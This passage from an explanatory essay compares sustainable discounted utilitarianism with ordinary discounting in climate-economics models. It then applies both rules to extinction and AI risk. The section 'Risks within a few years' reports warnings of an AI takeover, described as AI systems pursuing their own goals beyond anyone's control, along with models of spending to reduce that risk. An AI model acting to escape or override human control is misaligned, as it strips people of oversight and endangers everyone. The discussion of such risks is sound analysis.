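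DICE-2023 does not make a poorer future much more likely, because its damage still rises only with the square of warming. In the working-paper version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put the loss at 12.5% for 6°C of warming, whereas Dietz and Asheim's most pessimistic function gives 50%. A loss of 12.5%, spread over many decades, would rarely stop consumption from growing, so SDU and DU would support nearly the same emissions cuts. But Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using their function above about 4°C, where evidence is scarce and thresholds might matter. Results from DICE-2023 therefore don't rule out the disasters that drive the SDU result.

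Two other changes in the model make disasters more likely. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that average growth in consumption per person has a standard deviation of one percentage point a year. If the expected rate were 1.5%, there would be about a 7% chance of long-run decline even without climate damage. Their model also accounts for oceans and land absorbing a smaller share of emissions as total emissions rise. In the carbon-cycle comparison they cite, a century after a release of 5,000 billion tons of carbon, 70% is still in the air, compared with 30% for a release of 100 billion tons. Very high emissions therefore cause more warming than in the older model.

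Such a future looks less likely than it did in 2012. In DICE-2023, emissions per unit of output initially fall by 1.5% a year, compared with an average of 0.7% in Dietz and Asheim's runs. Warming stays between 1°C and 4°C for the first hundred years in all of Barrage and Nordhaus's scenarios, including one with only current policies. This lowers the value of further cuts under both rules and narrows the gap between them. Meanwhile, carbon dioxide has already passed 420 ppm, so meeting the tighter cap would now require lowering the concentration.

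The newest work on damage doesn't settle the question. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) criticises economists for presenting their damage functions with too much certainty, given that studies have produced very different results. Higher damage estimates would strengthen the case for emissions cuts under either rule, but they would widen the gap between SDU and DU only if the damage was severe enough to reverse growth.

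Nobody seems to have rerun SDU in a newer climate model. The economics database IDEAS lists dozens of works that cite Dietz and Asheim, and none of their titles suggests such a run. If someone reran it with DICE-2023 and current estimates of climate sensitivity, the gain under DU would probably be larger than 0.20% and the gap between the rules would probably be smaller than 4.5 points. The gap would still depend on what the modeller assumed about warming above 4°C.

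### Other welfare criteria in climate models

Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky put the Chichilnisky criterion into DICE. As the model cannot run forever, they replaced utility in the infinitely distant future with utility in its last period, around 2200. Welfare is then a weighted average of the discounted sum and this final utility. They tested several weights with Nordhaus's damage function and with Weitzman's steeper one. The optimal policies led to these peaks in warming:

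| Criterion | Nordhaus damage | Weitzman damage |
|---|---|---|
| DU (ρ = 1.5%) | 3.5°C | 2.9°C |
| Undiscounted utilitarianism | 2.6°C | 2.4°C |
| Chichilnisky, weight of 10⁻⁹ on the discounted sum | 3.3°C | 3.0°C |
| Chichilnisky, weight of 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8°C | 2.2°C |
| Chichilnisky, weight of 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0°C | 1.3°C |

The result depends almost entirely on the weight given to the final period, which nobody knows how to choose. If the final period gets one sixtieth of the total weight, the optimal policy is the same as under DU. As the weight falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹¹, the optimal policy moves from slightly stricter than DU to eliminating all emissions immediately. With the intermediate weight and Nordhaus's damage function, the optimal policy cuts emissions by only 5% in 2015, less than under DU, and by 100% in 2105. Output in 2155 is then little more than half of what it is under DU. The first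 and last generations benefit at the expense of those in between.

SDU avoids this problem because it needs no extra weight. However, Botzen and colleagues used a single best guess for each parameter, and output grows throughout their DU runs. SDU would have made no difference in those runs because the future is never poorer than the present, while the Chichilnisky criterion can require drastic emissions cuts to benefit people who would already be much richer than we are.

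A criterion closer to SDU adds the welfare of the worst-off generation to the discounted sum. Richard Tol tested it in 2013, and Botzen and colleagues report that it led to stricter policy than DU only when he combined very high damage, a high probability of decline and a heavy weight on the worst-off generation. This fits Dietz and Asheim's finding that giving priority to a poorer future changes little unless such a future is reasonably likely in the model. More familiar assumptions can matter just as much. In *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, the optimal warming in 2100 ranges from 1.1°C to 3.5°C, depending on the discount rate and the cost of cutting emissions.

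Dietz and Asheim expected SDU to make a bigger difference in models that treat regions separately. Average world consumption can keep growing while farmers on marginal land in Africa, or people on low-lying coasts in South and Southeast Asia, become poorer than they are today, and a model that uses only the world average leaves out their losses.

Rogna and Vogt's *Optimal climate policies under fairness preferences* (2022) studies fairness between regions with RICE, the regional version of DICE. It assumes that a region's utility falls when it is poorer or richer than others. In the benchmark values from their earlier working paper, *Accounting for Inequality Aversion Can Justify the 2° C Goal* (2021), the effect of being poorer is about three times as strong as the effect of being richer. When all regions cooperated, these preferences lowered peak warming from 2.86°C to about 2.66°C. When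 regions compared consumption instead of the utility they get from it, the peak was as low as 2.04°C.

Fairness between regions can thus justify deeper cuts, but this doesn't test Dietz and Asheim's expectation, because Rogna and Vogt compare regions with one another at the same date, not with their own descendants. *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* comes somewhat closer to a test because it covers more than 50 regions. Even when cooperation limits warming to 1.8°C in 2100, the ratio of the richest tenth's income to the poorest tenth's is 117% higher than it would be without climate damage. Climate damage therefore leaves the poorest further behind the richest, but SDU would treat them differently from DU only if they ended up poorer than today.

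A regional version of SDU would also have to specify whose present well-being is compared with whose future well-being. If a poor region faces decline and the rule is applied to that region alone, the costs its people bear today get no weight, even though they may be far poorer than anyone in Europe or North America, now or later.

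## What does the rule imply for long-run catastrophic risks such as those from AI?

A catastrophe caused by climate change, a pandemic, nuclear war or advanced AI could leave later generations poorer than we are, or prevent them from existing. Nobody seems to have applied SDU to AI or to human extinction, so the implications below come from working through the formula.

### The longtermist dispute

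Longtermists hold that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future matter more than anything else in the most important decisions. So many people could live in the future that even a slightly better chance of their existing, or of their living well, may outweigh large benefits today.

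The longtermist argument works only if ρ, the discount rate on future wellbeing, is close to zero. At a rate of 2%, wellbeing a thousand years from now counts for about one 400-millionth as much as the same wellbeing today. Longtermists therefore side with Ramsey, Cowen and Parfit against Arrow and other defenders of a positive ρ.

*The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the discount for the risk of extinction remains. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), also accepts this discount. Over long periods, it becomes large. If the chance of extinction is always 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

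The philosopher David Thorstad has used this kind of calculation to argue that the stakes are smaller than longtermists think. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity then survives four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk raises the average to five, because the risk returns in the next century. If the risk is 1% per century, removing it for this century raises the average from 99 to 100, which is again a gain of one century.

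*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that some dangers may be temporary. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives its arrival, most of the risk may be over. If the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, humanity survives 800 centuries on average, and removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000. This part of the dispute therefore depends on whether the danger will pass, which the choice of ρ cannot settle.

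### Richer futures and lasting declines

When the future keeps getting richer, SDU gives the same result as DU, so the discount factor of one 400-millionth applies under both. SDU therefore gives longtermists no support for applying a zero discount rate to the long and flourishing future they most want to protect.

SDU and DU can differ when utility rises and then falls, even if everyone in the future is better off than people today. Suppose that utility is 10 now, 20 in the next period and 12 forever after, with δ = 0.8. SDU gives no weight to the period at 20, because the people in it are better off than those who follow, so welfare is 11.6, compared with 12.88 under DU. If utility stayed at 20 forever, welfare would be 18 under both rules. Preventing the fall is therefore worth 6.4 under SDU and 5.12 under DU.

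The difference is much larger when a catastrophe leaves survivors permanently worse off than we are. Suppose utility is 10 for the next 200 years (20 periods), then has a 1% chance of dropping to 5 forever. To remove that risk, people today should be willing to give up 0.25 under SDU but only 0.003 under DU. Under SDU, the loss does not shrink with delay, but it is still multiplied by its probability, so if the risk were one in a million, the acceptable sacrifice would be 0.000025.

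Almost all of the extra willingness to pay comes from not discounting the loss. SDU also gives no weight to present costs in the collapse outcome, but this adds little because the risk is only 1%.

SDU gives awkward results for very distant declines because, as Dietz and Asheim prove, SDU welfare today can never be higher than SDU welfare from any later date. A lasting low point, whether it begins in 200 years or 200,000, therefore limits SDU welfare at every earlier date. If civilisation is certain to end up permanently poorer than it has ever been, SDU welfare depends only on that final level, not on how well people live in the meantime.

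A temporary disaster gets no such priority. If utility is 10 now, 2 in the next period and 15 forever after, welfare is 11.92 under both rules. Despite the collapse, the recovery makes the future as a whole better off than the present, so ordinary discounting applies.

### Extinction

Dietz and Asheim set aside the possibility that the world might end and took population as given. Their formula averages utility over the people who exist. This causes no problems when every policy leads to the same population, but it gives strange results when a policy affects whether anyone exists.

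Suppose utility is 10 now, population is constant and δ = 0.8. If humanity dies out after the present period, welfare is 10, because the present is the only period to average over. The table compares this with three futures in which humanity survives.

| What happens after the present | SDU | DU as an average | DU as a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Utility of 5 forever | 5 | 6 | 30 |
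| Utility of 10 forever | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Utility of 20 forever | 18 | 18 | 90 |

Under SDU, extinction counts as harmless if later generations would have been as well off as we are, and as an improvement if they would have been poorer, even if their lives would have been well worth living. Deaths short of extinction can also go uncounted. If a disaster killed nine people in ten and the survivors had a utility of 10 forever, welfare would still be 10.

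DU has the same flaw when written as an average, but it can be written as a plain sum instead, which ranks extinction below all three futures. SDU can't be written as a sum, because it compares present utility with future welfare, and the two must be on the same scale.

An obvious repair is to keep the average and give empty periods a utility of zero, but this would make all policies tie. Extinction would produce the stream (10, 0, 0, …), with an SDU welfare of 0, which is worse than any of the three futures. However, humanity will die out eventually under any policy, if only because the sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, so every stream ends in zeros. Periods with positive utility then get no weight, and every policy has a welfare of zero.

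Assigning zero utility to non-existence also doesn't work with the utility function in the DICE runs. With η = 2, its standard form is −1/c, where c is consumption. This is negative at every level of consumption, so extinction would rank above any life at all. Jones (2023) avoids this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* by adding a constant to utility, chosen so that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, in line with the values US policymakers use.

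### Criteria designed for extinction risk

*Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) ranks policies by expected total utility and gives people who never exist a utility of zero. It therefore discounts a generation's utility only for the probability that the generation will never live. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern reject any further discount as discrimination by date of birth. They defend their rule with a thought experiment in which an impartial observer has the same chance of being each person whose generation comes into existence.

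The sum is finite only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, which requires a high enough risk of extinction and slow enough population growth. Individual utility must also have upper and lower limits.

Chichilnisky and colleagues have in mind natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and assume that human action has a negligible effect on the risk. AI safety policy aims to change the risk, so an analyst can use the same sum but would have to calculate separate survival probabilities for each policy. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and cutting a one-off AI extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about ten years of everyone's wellbeing. But discounting at only 0.1% a year brings back the problem of heavy sacrifices for richer descendants.

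*Evaluating intergenerational risks* (Asheim and Zuber, 2016) extends rank-discounted utilitarianism to possible extinction, using a criterion that is a closer relative of SDU. The criterion describes each potential person by their lifetime wellbeing and their probability of existing. A future person with even odds of a good or a bad life counts as two potential people, each with a 50% probability of existing. The criterion ranks potential people from worst off to best off and gives less weight to those higher in the ranking. Adding a person improves the outcome only if their lifetime wellbeing is above a critical level.

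Suppose that each generation counts as one person, each rank gets 0.8 times the weight of the one below, and the critical level is 2. In the extinction example, extinction scores 8. If humanity survives for a very long time, the score is about 15 with a later utility of 5, 40 with 10, and 80 with 20, so survival is better in every case. With a critical level of 4, however, extinction scores 6 and survival at a later utility of 5 scores only 5, so the criterion can still rank extinction above a future of modest but worthwhile lives. Asheim and Zuber accept a positive critical level because it helps avoid the "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

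Asheim and Zuber's criterion also limits how much a very long future can be worth, even though it does not discount for time. In this example, the 20 worst-off generations carry about 99% of the weight, so adding thousands more well-off generations makes almost no difference. Longtermists therefore could not base their case on the number of future people alone.

### Very small probabilities

Critics of longtermism often object that it relies on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, an objection Greaves and MacAskill address. SDU is less exposed to it in one respect, because it averages utility per person. A trillion future people with a utility of 20 each have the same average as a billion, so an analyst cannot make a tiny probability decisive just by assuming a larger population.

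But a few terrible outcomes can still dominate the expected value, as they did in the DICE runs. With utility equal to −1/c, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If consumption today is 1 and there is a 0.1% chance of it falling forever to a thousandth of that level, removing the risk raises expected welfare by about 1, while doubling everyone's consumption forever raises it by only 0.5. DU would also favor removing the risk if the collapse were imminent, but would give the collapse little weight if it were centuries away, whereas SDU gives it full weight whenever it occurs.

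People could not survive on a thousandth of today's consumption, so a realistic analysis would need a minimum level of consumption, and the choice of that level could determine the result. The lower limit on utility that Chichilnisky and colleagues require would have a similar effect.

Jones compared AI with climate change on this point in a talk for Markus Academy (2023). Both have "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than under a bell curve. But many estimates of AI risk are not tiny. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites in later work, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The objection about small probabilities is weaker at that level, although a particular safety measure might still reduce the risk only very slightly.

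### Risks within a few years

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A few days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

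By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that many deaths are reasonably likely, but not certain. SDU would give priority to preventing a takeover that left survivors permanently poorer, but could rank extinction as harmless. In Dietz and Asheim's version, utility depends only on consumption, so people who had lost all control over their future but lived in material comfort would count as better off than we are.

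Over three years, a ρ of 2% reduces the weight of a loss by only about 6%. If a takeover began a permanent decline three years from now, DU would therefore give the decline about 94% of the weight that SDU does, and a government's choice between the two rules would make little difference.

The value of ρ still matters if the loss is permanent. If humanity would otherwise live on at today's level of wellbeing, extinction in three years would destroy the equivalent of about 48 years of present wellbeing at a ρ of 2%, and about 998 years at 0.1%. Because the extinction is so near, discounting matters little for the deaths of people alive now, but it still matters for the loss of all later generations.

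Even so, protecting people alive now may be enough to justify a lot of spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the US government's usual value of about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can at most halve that risk, and spending a full year's output would cut it by a quarter.

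In Jones's model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year on reducing AI risk if future generations get no weight, and 29.5% if one future generation as large as today's population is counted. Jones discounts at about 1% a year, and his formula implies that doubling the rate would lower the 15.8% figure only to just under 15%. How well the spending works matters more than the discount rate. When Jones varied the assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very low or too hard to reduce.

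Jones (2023) examines how much extinction risk is worth accepting for AI's benefits. In the simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The discount rate cancels out because it scales the gains and losses equally, but the answer depends heavily on η. If η is 1, society should accept a 33% risk of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if η is 2, it should stop using AI after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk for a 57% gain in consumption.

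In a second model, AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, and a lower discount rate can either reduce or increase the risk society should accept. If AI made consumption infinite at once and η were 2, society should accept a risk of up to 7.1%. With a much lower discount rate, the limit falls to 3.1%, because more of the value at stake lies in the future. But if AI also halved the death rate, lowering the discount rate would raise the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the benefits of longer lives would count for more.

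Using SDU in these models would not improve them. Consumption keeps growing in every outcome where humanity survives, so SDU and DU give the same results for those outcomes. The only other outcome is extinction, which SDU cannot evaluate sensibly.
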